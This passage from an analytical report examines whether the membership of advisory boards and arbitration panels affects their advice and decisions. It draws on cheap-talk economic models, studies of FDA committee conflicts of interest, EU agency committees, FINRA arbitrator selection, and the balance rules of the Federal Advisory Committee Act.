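The bottom row is the same as having no advice, because an adviser with only one possible message can't convey any information. In this example, an adviser becomes useless once their bias reaches a quarter of the range.

The police gain nothing from their bias on average. The complaints body sets a limit of 15 days 30 per cent of the time and 65 days the rest of the time, which averages 50 days, the same as if it knew everything. But the bias makes the limits less precise, which hurts the police too, since they also dislike limits that are far off. With a bias of ten days, the complaints body would do better by letting the representative choose the limit. The limit would always be ten days too long, but the average squared error would be 0.01 instead of 0.031. With a bias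 of 30 days, letting the representative choose would give an error of 0.09, slightly worse than taking no advice.

Crawford and Sobel show that, under certain assumptions, the decision-maker does better as the adviser's preferences move closer to its own. This is a good argument for independent members, whose bias should be small, provided they know enough to be useful. Asking yes-or-no questions may be another partial remedy. Kawamura, who studied consultation with interested parties, finds that yes-or-no answers are a robust way to communicate when the main problem is exaggeration. A complaints body might learn more by asking a force whether 30 days is enough than by asking how many days it needs.

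### A second adviser from the same side

A regulator that distrusts one police representative might invite another. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) examine this case with two experts who both know all the facts, the second of whom speaks after hearing the first. In their model, the decision-maker never benefits from consulting both experts if they are biased in the same direction, but always does if they are biased in opposite directions.

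In the time-limit example, a superintendent who hears a chief officer exaggerate the work involved has no reason to correct him, because both want a longer limit. A complainants' lawyer wants a shorter one and would gladly object, so if the lawyer has the chance and stays silent, the complaints body has some reason to believe the chief officer. One statement from each expert still can't reveal everything they know, but Krishna and Morgan show that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal may do so if the experts' biases are opposed.

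How much advisers reveal depends heavily on the order in which they speak. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, explains how two advisers with the same bias can reveal everything if they report separately and at the same time. The complaints body asks two police organisations for the right time limit and announces that it will believe the lower figure. If one tells the truth, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, because the complaints body will ignore the higher figure. Understating it would produce a limit that is too short for both. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, prove that such an arrangement exists whenever the advisers' biases point the same way, however large they are. Large biases in opposite directions rule out full revelation in their model, so in theory two allies can be more informative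 than two opponents.

Battaglini gives two reasons to doubt that this would work in practice. The two organisations could agree beforehand to add ten days each, and neither would have a reason to break the agreement. The arrangement also fails if each adviser has even a tiny chance of being mistaken about the facts, because the complaints body can no longer treat a disagreement as proof that somebody lied. Members of an advisory board meet regularly, hear one another speak and can telephone each other beforehand, so Krishna and Morgan's version seems the better guide to a board, although a regulator that took written advice from each member separately could come closer to Battaglini's.

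### Who goes looking for evidence

Real advisers often have to spend time and money finding things out, and a biased adviser may not bother. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015), an adviser who has to spend time or money on gathering information passes on everything he knows but chooses to learn less, because there is little point in gathering details that the decision-maker would not believe. A police representative could therefore answer every question honestly and still know very little about how complainants fared, because the representative had no reason to find out.

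Advisers with opposed interests have stronger reasons to look for evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares a single investigator who gathers evidence for both sides with two advocates who each gather it for one side. The decision-maker cannot see how hard anyone works and can reward people only according to the decision it reaches. Evidence for both sides cancels out and leaves the status quo in place, so a single investigator who finds both is rewarded no more than one who finds nothing.

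Suppose, for illustration, that a search on either side has a 30 per cent chance of finding something, and that the investigator earns a reward only when the evidence changes the decision. Searching one side changes it 30 per cent of the time. Searching both changes it 42 per cent of the time, because the findings sometimes cancel out, so the second search adds only 12 percentage points to the investigator's chance of a reward. An advocate whose opponent is also searching wins 21 per cent of the time by searching and never wins otherwise, so the same search adds 21 points to the advocate's chance. The decision-maker can therefore offer an advocate a smaller reward for the same work.

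Advisory board members do not usually earn rewards of this sort, but a police union and a charity for bereaved families already care which way the decision goes. *Partisan Advocates*, a later article that extends this theory, similarly concludes that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. However, a small charity may want evidence that it cannot afford to collect.

Lefebvre and Martimort (2026), in *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying*, challenge the idea that rivalry makes people search harder. In their model, interest groups can hide evidence but cannot forge it. If only one group covers an issue and it reports nothing, the decision-maker suspects it of hiding unwelcome evidence, so the group searches harder to avoid that suspicion. When an opponent covers the same issue, silence is harder to interpret because either group might be hiding something, so both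 can search a little less. When an ally covers the issue, each group leaves some of the searching to the other.

Their formulas make it possible to compare these incentives. Suppose the truth about an issue is equally likely to favour either side, and every group covering the issue has a 50 per cent chance of discovering it. The benefit of a little more searching is then 0.33 for a group on its own, 0.25 for a group facing an opponent and 0.20 for a group with an ally. An ally therefore weakens the incentive more than an opponent does, even in a model that is unfavourable to rivalry. Two groups may still find more between them than one would, even if each tries less hard. But Lefebvre and Martimort also cite work by Kartik, Lee and Wu in which adding experts can discourage searching so much that the decision-maker is worse off.

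This model assumes that every group has money to spare for research and that the decision-maker knows roughly how hard each group is expected to look. Neither assumption fits complainants' organisations well. If a charity says nothing about how caseworkers treat appellants, it may have found no problem, or it may have had nobody free to check. A regulator that took its silence as evidence of fair treatment could be badly wrong.

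### Several issues, and divisions within one side

So far the adviser and the regulator have disagreed about a single number, but most regulatory decisions have several parts. Battaglini (2002), the published version of the 1999 paper, shows that with two or more advisers and more than one issue, a decision-maker can generally learn everything the advisers know, even when the conflict of interest is extremely large. The decision-maker believes each adviser only on the matters where that adviser has no reason to mislead.

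This matters for a board on which one side holds most of the seats, because the organisations on that side may want different things. Chief officers and the Police Federation had different interests when the IPCC was deciding whether an officer or the whole force was at fault. Chief officers might want leniency for the force but agree with the complaints body about how severely to treat the officer, while the Federation might want leniency for the officer but agree with the complaints body about the force. The complaints body could then ask the chief officers about the officer and the Federation about the force. The chief officers would have no reason to lie about the officer, and they could not change the finding against the force because the complaints body would rely on the Federation for that. In theory, the complaints body could learn everything it needed from the two police organisations,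 even with no complainants on the board.

The method fails if both organisations want the same change, or exactly opposite changes. The complaints body must also know what each wants. Battaglini uses the 1977 debate over the American Clean Air Act as an example of advisers with different concerns. Environmental groups supplied extensive information about health and the environment, while their opponents argued almost entirely about the economy, especially jobs in the car industry. Congress learned a good deal from both sides despite their strong biases.

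Ambrus and Takahashi found a further limit, which affects any regulator with a fixed budget. In their example, a policymaker divides money between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Following Battaglini's method, the policymaker would take the education figure from the right-wing analyst and the military figure from the left-wing one. But the two figures might add up to more than the budget. The policymaker needs a response to this that rewards neither analyst for lying, and no such response exists if their biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions. The policymaker can still learn something from them, even if their biases are very large, as long as those biases are not completely opposed. A complaints body that must divide a limited number of investigators between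 deaths in custody, corruption and everyday misconduct faces the same kind of problem.

A more basic difficulty is that the advisers in Battaglini's model, like those in Krishna and Morgan's, already know all the relevant facts, so an opposing adviser is useful only as a check on the other's honesty. The people who sit on real boards know different things. Chief officers may be candid about staffing and still not know what an investigator told a bereaved family, or why someone with a good case never complained. Models in which everybody knows the same facts therefore understate what a regulator loses when a board has no one from the complainants' side. They also undervalue a second police member, since a customs officer and a London police officer can each report things the other has not seen.

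### Checking the advice and remembering who gave it

Regulators can sometimes check what advisers tell them, unlike the decision-maker in a cheap-talk model. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie, because the decision-maker can verify what they disclose. Even one biased adviser may then reveal a lot. A force that needs 60 days to answer complaints will produce records to prove it. A force that needs 50 will do the same, so that the complaints body does not mistake it for one that needs 20. Eventually only the forces with the weakest case have a reason to stay silent, and the complaints body can guess that a silent force is one of them.

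That works if the complaints body knows the records exist and has time to read them, but less well for facts that nobody has recorded. In its first four years, the IPCC did not survey complainants about how it handled their cases, so no document could have confirmed or contradicted what a board member told it about complainants' experience. The volume of technical submissions that Wagner describes is another obstacle, because a regulator with the right to check everything may still have too few staff to check much of it.

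Concern for reputation can also restrain a biased adviser. *A Theory of Advocates* describes an advocate who advises a planner on a series of important decisions. After each decision, the planner learns something about how accurate the advice was, which gives the advocate a reason to be less self-serving. Members of an advisory board deal with the regulator for years, so they also risk their reputations by misleading it. But this restraint depends on the regulator being able to tell later whether the advice was good. The regulator can fairly easily test a prediction that forces will miss a 30-day deadline, although the forces themselves can influence the result. If a member wrongly says that complainants are broadly satisfied, the regulator may never discover the mistake unless it hears from complainants some other way.

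A second adviser from the same side therefore adds nothing when the advisers know the same facts, speak in turn about one issue and say things that the regulator cannot check, but this is not a general rule. The case for an opposing adviser is stronger, because such an adviser can expose exaggeration, has reasons to look for different evidence and usually knows different things. Expecting opposing advisers to reveal everything depends on much more fragile conditions. A complainant-side member is thus most valuable where the police have a common interest and written records are poor, such as on how complainants experience the process.

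### Why small numbers still matter

Because none of these models involves a vote, one opposing adviser can correct an exaggeration as well as ten can. The theory therefore gives no reason for complainants to have as many seats as the police. On that reasoning, two complainant-side members out of fifteen might be enough, but only if at least one is present when the board forms its advice.

Boards often leave detailed work to smaller groups. The table gives the chance that a working group of four, picked at random from a board's members, includes nobody from the complainant side. The first two rows use the police board's membership before and after the lawyers left, assuming nothing else changed.

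| Board | Complainant-side members | Chance that a group of four has none |
|---|---|---|
| 16 members | 3 | 39% |
| 15 members | 2 | 52% |
| 14 members | 1 | 71% |
| 15 members | 5 | 15% |

If four members are picked at random from the board of fifteen, which has two complainant-side members, the chance that the working group has nobody from that side is 13/15 × 12/14 × 11/13 × 10/12, or about 52 per cent. If one of the two leaves and nobody replaces them, the complainant side's share of the seats falls from 13 per cent to 7 per cent, and the chance that a working group has nobody from that side rises to 71 per cent. Even while both are on the board, when one gets a place in a group, the chance that the other is in the same group is only 3 in 14, or about 21 per cent.

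Absences have a similar effect on full meetings. If each complainant-side member misses one meeting in five, independently of any other, a board with one such member will have nobody from that side at 20 per cent of its meetings, compared with 4 per cent for a board with two.

In practice, a chair would not normally choose group members at random. A chair who chose them for their technical knowledge of policing could leave out the complainant side more often than these figures suggest. One who wanted balance could reserve a place for that side in every group, but this gets harder as the number of complainant-side members falls. If only one remains and four groups are at work, that person has to attend all four, and each group hears about complainants from the same organisation.

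## Does membership measurably change what boards advise or decide?

Ideally, researchers would measure the effect of membership by comparing the advice of boards filled by lottery with that of boards chosen in the usual way. But regulators don't appoint advisers by lottery, so researchers have to study existing boards.

Cause and effect are hard to separate. Suppose advisers with ties to drug companies vote for new drugs more often than their colleagues do. The money may have swayed them, but companies may also prefer to hire experts who already think well of their products. Or the advisers with ties may sit on committees that happen to see better drugs. Comparing votes on the same drug at the same meeting rules out the last explanation but doesn't separate the first two. It also misses any influence members have on one another. If an adviser with ties persuades the whole committee, everybody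 votes the same way and the comparison shows no difference.

### Votes on American drug committees

Most of the usable evidence on advisory bodies comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because its committees of outside experts vote in public and members' financial interests are announced at the meeting. The committees advise on whether a drug is safe and effective, and the FDA then decides.

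Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for disclosing too little about its advisers' finances. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one voting participant declared a financial interest, most often consulting work or investments. Committee members stood aside in only 1 per cent of their appearances.

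The researchers found 76 meetings with a suitable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug and used one vote from each. They compared members with and without ties at the same meeting, leaving out meetings where everyone voted the same way or nobody had the relevant tie. In the table, a figure above 1 means members with ties were more likely to vote for the drug. If the interval includes 1, the difference could easily be due to chance.

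| Member's financial tie | Meetings compared | Relative chance of voting for the drug | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the drug's maker | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |
| To a competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| To either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |

The bottom row means that if 60 per cent of members without ties voted for a drug, about 66 per cent of those with ties did. This calculation concerns individual votes, so the article is mistaken in describing the figure as a 10 per cent greater likelihood that the meeting would favour the drug. Across whole meetings, the researchers found no relationship between the share of members with ties and the result.

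They also recalculated each vote without the members who had ties. The margin in favour of the drug fell at 31 meetings, rose at eight and stayed the same at four. The falls are weaker evidence of bias than the count suggests, because many votes were unanimously in favour, and removing any three people from a 12–0 vote cuts the margin by three. The recalculation did not reverse any recommendation.

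The oddest result is that members who owned shares in a rival company supported the drug more, even though they would normally gain if the committee rejected it. FDA staff cited this result in a reply described by Golec and Vernon (2009) in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*. The staff argued that the proper question was whether members voted for their own financial interest, and that on Lurie's figures members tended to vote against it.

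The reply is right about narrow self-interest, but the committees may still be biased. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may be a sign of a generally favourable attitude to the industry. That would resemble the shared outlook that Kwak calls cultural capture, and it would be harder to remove than a financial tie, because a member who sells the shares keeps the attitude. As alternative explanations, Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out the worst ties to a drug's own maker, and that 11 meetings are too few to reveal much about the ties that remained.

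Lurie later joined the FDA as an associate commissioner and then moved to the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), another consumer group. In testimony to the FDA, CSPI (2024) called the relationship he reported in 2006 "small" and urged the agency to keep committee votes. If the FDA ended the votes, researchers would also lose the easiest way to study the committees.

### Ties to one company and ties to several

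A much larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), compared members by type of tie, using 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour of members with no ties. For members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, the odds ratio was 1.16, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. For members who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor, it was 4.97.

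Odds ratios sound larger than the voting differences they describe. If a member with no ties has a 60 per cent chance of supporting the sponsor, these ratios imply a chance of about 69 per cent for a member tied only to the sponsor, 63 per cent for one tied to several companies, and 88 per cent for one who advises only the sponsor. The same researcher, now publishing as Genevieve Kanter, has put the overall effect of a tie to the sponsor at about 10 percentage points, according to AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*.

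It makes sense that an exclusive tie would matter more, because an expert who works for several rival companies has less to lose by disappointing one of them. But the figure for sponsors' advisory boards probably exaggerates the effect of the appointment itself, since a company has good reason to invite people who already believe in its approach. The study shows that these members vote differently, but not how they would have voted if the company had never approached them.

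Even a real difference of this size would seldom change a committee's recommendation. If 12 members of a 13-member committee each have an independent 60 per cent chance of voting yes, they split six–six about 18 per cent of the time. Only then does the thirteenth vote decide the result, so raising that member's chance of voting yes by nine percentage points would change the outcome at about one meeting in 60. Real committees agree more often than this (34 of Lurie's 76 votes were unanimous), so the true figure is probably lower. This is consistent with Lurie's sample, in which no result depended on members with ties.

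Several such members could, however, change the result of a close vote. In 2005, at a meeting outside Lurie's sample, an FDA committee considered three painkillers from the group known as COX-2 inhibitors. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 per cent among advisers without conflicts. Lurie and colleagues report that without the first group, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. One meeting can't establish a general effect.

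Golec and Vernon reasoned that an adviser who owns a company's shares has little to gain from a biased vote if committee meetings barely move the share price. They examined how 24 meetings from 2006 affected prices. The 14 meetings on general topics had no detectable effect, and the ten on particular drugs had mostly weak negative effects.

The FDA paid for this research, which covered one year and only 12 companies at the drug-specific meetings. Share prices also don't measure the value of a consulting contract or a future employer's goodwill. But an adviser with $25,000 in shares gains only $250 if the price rises by 1 per cent, which seems a weak incentive to recommend an unsafe drug. If members with ties do vote differently, their outlook and continuing relationships are more likely causes than the day's profit on their shares.

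### A changed vote need not be a worse one

None of these studies shows that the members with ties were wrong, and those members may have known more about the drug. Lurie and colleagues mention a committee that discussed whether a diabetes drug, muraglitazar, damaged the heart. No cardiologist attended, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict of interest. Excluding him may have made the meeting more independent but less able to judge the evidence. The trade-off is not always this sharp, since seven of the 16 committees kept the rate of declared conflicts at or below 20 per cent and presumably still found people who understood the drugs.

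Researchers need a standard for good advice to judge whether a different membership would improve it. Canen and Iaryczower (2024) try to supply one in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, which studies FDA committees that met between 2007 and 2020. They use software to turn what presenters told the committee into signals for or against the product. They also build a mathematical model in which members learn from these signals, decide when to stop asking questions, and vote. A recommendation counts as correct if the committee supports a safe and effective product or rejects one that is not.

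When the researchers pooled all the votes, patient representatives were about seven percentage points less likely than otherwise similar members to vote for approval. When they compared people voting on the same question, the gap fell to about two points, which could be chance. Much of the original difference therefore seems to have come from which questions patient representatives voted on. Government scientists were still about six points less likely to vote for approval in this stricter comparison.

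In the model, the chance of a correct recommendation in a typical case is above 80 per cent at seven of the 15 committees and below 50 per cent at four. Those four handled either good or bad products exceptionally well and the other kind badly, for instance by supporting nearly all the good products but too many of the bad ones. Their poor results in the model are due almost entirely to members' preferences rather than to a lack of information.

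The simulations gave less support for changing a committee's members than this suggests. Replacing them with government scientists, or with people from leading research institutions, did not always improve accuracy. More cautious members would presumably help a committee that approves too readily and harm one that is already too cautious. Cutting the time for questions generally reduced accuracy a lot.

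These results depend on the model's estimate of which products deserved approval, which is based on the presentations and members' explanations of their votes, not on what later happened to patients. The study is good evidence that changing a committee's membership can make its decisions better or worse, but much weaker evidence of how accurate any particular committee is.

The FDA also makes its own judgement after a committee votes. Canen and Iaryczower cite a federal database in which the agency fully followed 84 per cent of its committees' recommendations and partly followed another 10 per cent. This doesn't prove that the committees persuaded the FDA, since both see much the same evidence. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, finds that when the two disagreed, the FDA was more likely than its advisers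 to favour approval. The FDA also sought committee votes less often as the period went on, and a committee's membership can affect a decision only if the regulator consults the committee.

### Who holds the consumer's seat?

By law, an FDA drug committee includes a consumer representative, who is supposed to speak for the general public. Since 1991 the FDA has also appointed patient representatives, who speak for people with the disease under discussion or their carers. These representatives are the committees' closest equivalent to the police board's complainant-side members, although most patients taking a drug have no complaint against its maker.

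Consumer groups object that some of these representatives are too close to the industry. In *The Patient, Consumer, and Public Health Coalition Testified*, Phillips (2024) told the FDA that many consumer representatives would fit better in a patient or industry seat. The FDA's criteria call for representatives who can analyse scientific data and who have links to independent consumer or community groups or a record of public-interest advocacy. Phillips said that very few representatives met these criteria, but gave no count.

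*Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. A consumer representative attended all but ten of the meetings, and a patient representative all but one. At 38 per cent of the meetings, at least one of the two representatives was active in an advocacy organisation that took money from drug companies that year. At 11 per cent of all the meetings, the organisation took money from the company whose drug was under review.

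The figures varied widely between committees. On the committee for nervous system drugs, a consumer representative had a link to an industry-funded organisation at 89 per cent of meetings. Because only 39 people filled the consumer seat at 224 meetings, one or two long-serving members could account for a figure that high. The researchers assumed that an organisation took no industry money if they found no record of its donors, so the true rates may be higher.

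These ties are weaker than a consulting fee because the money goes to an organisation, not to the member. But many representatives held senior posts, and someone who has to keep a charity solvent may well think about its donors. Among those affiliated with an advocacy organisation, about half of the patient representatives and three-quarters of the consumer representatives were founders, directors or board members.

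The FDA doesn't automatically bar a member who actively participates in an organisation with financial ties to the sponsor. Its 2016 draft guidance calls this an "appearance issue", which the member has to disclose to the agency. The agency can then allow the member to take part. It grants such permissions at 27 per cent of meetings and has never published them. The disclosure form covers the subject under "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2 per cent of the form and doesn't explicitly mention advocacy organisations. In October 2026, Kanter and Mankowitz were still calling on the FDA to finish the guidance, rewrite the form and publish the permissions.

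The study supports the complaint about who holds the seats, but it did not test whether representatives with these links vote differently, so it does not show how much this affects the committees' advice.

The public can also speak at the meetings, but these sessions are a poor substitute for an independent consumer member. HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval* (2025) reports that most of the 1,481 testimonies given between 2015 and 2023 supported approval. According to PharmaVoice, speakers disclosed a conflict of interest in 43 per cent of the testimonies, although the FDA encourages disclosure but does not require it. Many had accepted travel or lodging from a company. Patients who want a new treatment have their own reasons to attend, so the companies did not necessarily create this support, but they made it easier for supporters to attend.

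### Closed committees can be more diverse than open consultations

European evidence also suggests that opening consultations to everyone doesn't produce balanced participation. At the nine European Union agencies that Arras and Beyers studied, closed committees were more diverse than public consultations. Non-business groups, such as consumer organisations, environmental charities and trade unions, made up 21 per cent of committee members but only 6 per cent of those who responded to consultations in 2013 and 2014. Businesses that the agencies regulated made up 42 per cent of committee members and 54 per cent of respondents.

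The contrast was sharpest at the European Medicines Agency, whose founding rules provide for patients' organisations and healthcare professionals on its committees but not for the drug industry. Regulated businesses made up 50 per cent of consultation respondents there but 7 per cent of committee members, while non-business groups made up 2 per cent of respondents and 45 per cent of members. The shift was also large at the European Banking Authority, where regulated businesses supplied 77 per cent of responses and 37 per cent of committee members, and the non-business share was 2 per cent of responses and 23 per cent of members. A consumer group that lacks the resources to answer every technical consultation may still be able to fill a permanent seat.

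But some agencies differed from the average, with the regulated industry making up a larger share of committee members than of consultation respondents. At the European Food Safety Authority, regulated businesses accounted for about a quarter of respondents and half of committee members. Non-business groups also had a larger share on the committees there, while the groups with smaller shares were mainly independent experts and professional bodies. At the aviation safety agency, the regulated industry accounted for 65 per cent of respondents and 72 per cent of committee members.

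Existing access also mattered. About half of all committee members also sat on one of the European Commission's expert groups, which advise at an earlier stage of lawmaking. With other characteristics held at their average, an organisation in one of these groups had an estimated 43 per cent chance of a committee seat, compared with 8 per cent for one outside them. A committee can therefore include several kinds of organisation and still draw heavily on those that already advise the Commission.

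Arras and Beyers also warn that members who represent different groups do not necessarily hold different opinions. Other research on financial regulation has found that businesses outside the financial sector often want much the same rules as the banks. A committee could therefore have a more varied membership without hearing more disagreement.

### Arbitrators decide, and companies help choose them

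When a body has decision power, a member's bias can harm people directly, without a regulator first deciding whether to follow the body's advice. American stockbrokers' contracts almost always require customers to take disputes to arbitration, where one or three arbitrators issue a binding award that the customer generally cannot appeal. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates the brokers, runs the system.

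Traditionally, a panel of three has a public chair, another public member and a non-public member with a background in the financial industry. Since 2011, customers have been able to ask for a panel of three public arbitrators instead. Customers with better lawyers or stronger cases may be more likely to ask for these panels, so larger awards from them would not alone prove that the industry member had been holding awards down.

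Evidence on individual arbitrators bears a little more directly on this question. Choi, Fisch and Pritchard studied cases from 1998 to 2000 and found that arbitrators with industry experience tended to give lower awards, as did those whom the parties selected more often (cited in Egan, Matvos and Seru, *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, 2025). The second finding suggests that an arbitrator's background is only part of the problem, and Egan and colleagues investigate it using data on about 4,700 customer disputes between 1998 and 2019.

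They first estimated how generous each arbitrator was, after allowing for the type of case, place and date. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry than average awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

The selection procedure is close to the ideal lottery. A computer draws a list of arbitrators at random and sends it to both sides. Under the rules in force from 2007, each side could strike four names from a list of ten and then ranked the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking got the case. Neither side can influence who appears on the random list, so any consistent pattern in who gets chosen must come from the striking and ranking.

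Suppose the ten arbitrators are numbered from 1, the friendliest to customers, to 10, the friendliest to brokers. If both sides know this, the customer strikes 7 to 10 and the broker strikes 1 to 4, which leaves 5 and 6. If only the broker knows, it still strikes 1 to 4, but the customer strikes four names blindly. The remaining arbitrators then average 7.5, and the broker's ranking of them pushes the choice further in its favour.

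The records fit the second explanation. Industry-friendly arbitrators were 50 per cent more likely to be chosen from a list than customer-friendly ones. For 536 cases, Egan and colleagues had the random lists and could compare the arbitrators the parties chose with those they rejected. Brokerage firms were better than customers at eliminating arbitrators who favoured the other side. Their advantage grew with their experience of arbitration and shrank when the customer had a specialist lawyer.

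The selection process also makes the whole pool of arbitrators somewhat more favourable to the industry. Arbitrators earn money only when the parties select them. In the researchers' model, brokers can tell which arbitrators are friendly to the industry and customers cannot, so an arbitrator who wants work has a reason to avoid annoying brokers. This pressure affects even arbitrators whose own idea of a fair award was neutral. A well-informed customer can therefore avoid the most industry-friendly arbitrators but cannot find one who is unaffected.

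Egan and colleagues estimate that choosing arbitrators without either side's input would raise the average award by $60,000. They attribute about 60 per cent of this increase to removing the brokers' advantage in choosing arbitrators, and the rest to removing the pressure that selection puts on the arbitrator pool. Their model also predicts that some well-meant reforms would backfire. Doubling arbitrators' pay would reduce the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators would gain more from being selected, and allowing more strikes would mainly help the side that knows which arbitrators to strike.

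The evidence on selection is unusually strong because the lists were random. The dollar figures are less certain because they depend on the model's estimate of what arbitrators would have awarded if they had not been competing for work. That estimate reflects what arbitrators think is fair, which may differ from what each customer deserved. The industry objects that a more generous system would attract baseless claims. Egan and colleagues estimate that a weak claim under the present system has an expected gain of $2,150 before the costs of arbitration, which gives customers little reason to file one.

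This research also shows that removing industry members may not be enough. When a single arbitrator hears a case, the list contains only public arbitrators, but the parties still choose by striking and ranking names, so the brokers' better information can still tilt the choice.

The table sets out the main findings, with advisory bodies first.

| Study | Body | Effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
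| Lurie and colleagues | FDA drug committees (advisory) | Members with any tie were 10% more likely to vote for a drug; no recommendation changed | Weak: few usable meetings, and the effect came from ties to competitors |
| Pham-Kanter | FDA drug committees (advisory) | Odds of a pro-sponsor vote were 1.49 times as high with ties only to the sponsor; no clear effect with ties to several companies | Moderate: large sample, but companies choose whom to hire |
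| Golec and Vernon | FDA drug committees (advisory) | Meetings had little effect on share prices | Weak: one year of meetings and an indirect test of bias |
| Canen and Iaryczower | FDA committees (advisory) | New members would not improve accuracy on every committee | Moderate on voting differences, weaker on accuracy |
| Kanter and Mankowitz | FDA patient and consumer seats (advisory) | Representatives had links to industry-funded groups at 38% of meetings | Good on links, none on votes |
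| Arras and Beyers | EU agency committees (advisory) | Non-business groups were 21% of committee members and 6% of consultation respondents | Good on who took part, none on the advice |
| Egan and colleagues | FINRA arbitration panels (binding decisions) | Industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to be chosen; neutral selection would add about $60,000 to the average award | Strong on selection, moderate on the sum |

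## Do legal rules on balanced membership work?

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) has required American agencies to balance the membership of their advisory boards since 1972. It applies to committees that the President or a federal agency sets up or uses to get advice. In 2007, 52 agencies had 915 active committees, according to official figures in Walters (2012), *The Justiciability of Fair Balance under the Federal Advisory Committee Act*. Congress passed the Act because it wanted to stop agencies wasting money on worthless committees and feared that some committees favoured one interest over the public's.

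Courts have enforced the balanced-membership rule most clearly against a board that left out one side entirely. The rule would probably be much less effective against a board like the IPCC's, which gave the complainants' side a few seats.

### What the Act requires

Two provisions concern membership. The first requires a committee to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view its members represent and in relation to the work it does. The second requires the document that sets up the committee to contain safeguards so that neither the appointing official nor a special interest will "inappropriately" influence its advice. This addresses the risk that even a well-mixed committee can lack independence if the official who picked its members steers its recommendations.

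Other provisions make committees easier to monitor. Each committee must have a public charter and a federal official who attends its meetings. The committee must announce meetings at least 15 days ahead, generally hold them in public, and make its papers available.

The General Services Administration, which oversees the system, has issued more detailed regulations. Until recently, these regulations told agencies to consider "a cross-section of those directly affected, interested, and qualified". That wording comes close to requiring seats for affected parties, but an agency can consider a group and still leave it out. The current version also tells agencies to consider the groups that a committee's recommendations might affect.

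### Representatives and special government employees

Balance rules apply to the committee as a whole. Separate ethics rules cover each member's own interests, and these depend on how the agency classifies the member. Someone appointed for personal expertise is normally a "special government employee", a temporary official who must disclose financial interests and generally needs a waiver to work on a matter that affects those interests. Representative members don't face these rules, because they are expected to have a stake.

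An agency can avoid a conflict check by appointing an adviser as a representative instead of a special government employee. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004) that some agencies had appointed people as representatives despite wanting their independent judgement. A toxicologist who consults for chemical companies would have to disclose that work if appointed as a special government employee, but the agency would not have to ask about it if it called her a representative of toxicologists.

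The paperwork gives agencies some reason to prefer that label. In *Reforming the Federal Advisory Committee Landscape for Improved Evidence-based Decision Making*, the Federation of American Scientists complains that special government employees must file a disclosure form before every meeting even when nothing has changed. It suggests an electronic system that members could update. That would reduce the burden without removing the check, but it wouldn't help when an agency had put members in the wrong class.

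### Can a judge decide what is balanced?

American courts have disagreed for decades about whether they can enforce the balance rule. Judges normally refuse to review a decision if the law gives them no meaningful standard to apply, and the phrase "fairly balanced" is vague.

Three appeal judges reached three different conclusions in a 1989 case about a food safety committee. Of the committee's 18 members, six worked in the food industry and six for federal agencies. The other six were academics, researchers from private firms and state officials. The challengers objected that many members had industry ties and that none was a consumer representative with public health expertise.

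Judge Silberman thought courts should not hear the claim. He reasoned that there are endless points of view on food safety, and that a judge who reduced them to a few categories would be treating them like political parties. Even "consumer representative" usually meant somebody who wanted more regulation, although people who want less also have theories about what is good for consumers. The divided interests of credit card customers over late fees show that this difficulty is real.

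Judge Edwards replied that a rule can be imprecise and still be law. Judge Friedman took a position between the two. He would consider the claim but leave the appointing official wide discretion, and he suggested a challenge might succeed if industry were the only group represented. He and Silberman agreed that the lower court was right to dismiss the case.

Other courts have also disagreed. In 2008 the federal appeals court for the western states refused to review the makeup of trade advisory committees that had no members with a public health background. The law on those committees required representation only "insofar as is practicable", and the judges found nothing in FACA that specified which perspectives had to be represented. Appeals courts elsewhere had accepted such claims in 1999 and 2004, though in the 1999 case the court stressed that agencies have considerable discretion.

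Walters concluded in 2012 that the balance rule was generally unused. By 2020 the law, or at least judges' reading of it, had changed. The Boston appeals court ruled that year that courts could enforce the outer limits of balance and influence, and a Washington trial judge, John Bates, wrote that most appeals courts agreed. A challenger can therefore usually get an American court to review a board's balance, but an agency that has included some members from the other side has a good chance of winning.

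The IPCC's advisory board would probably have passed Friedman's test, because the police were not the only group represented. Judges would be reluctant to say whether the complainants' side should have had two seats or five.

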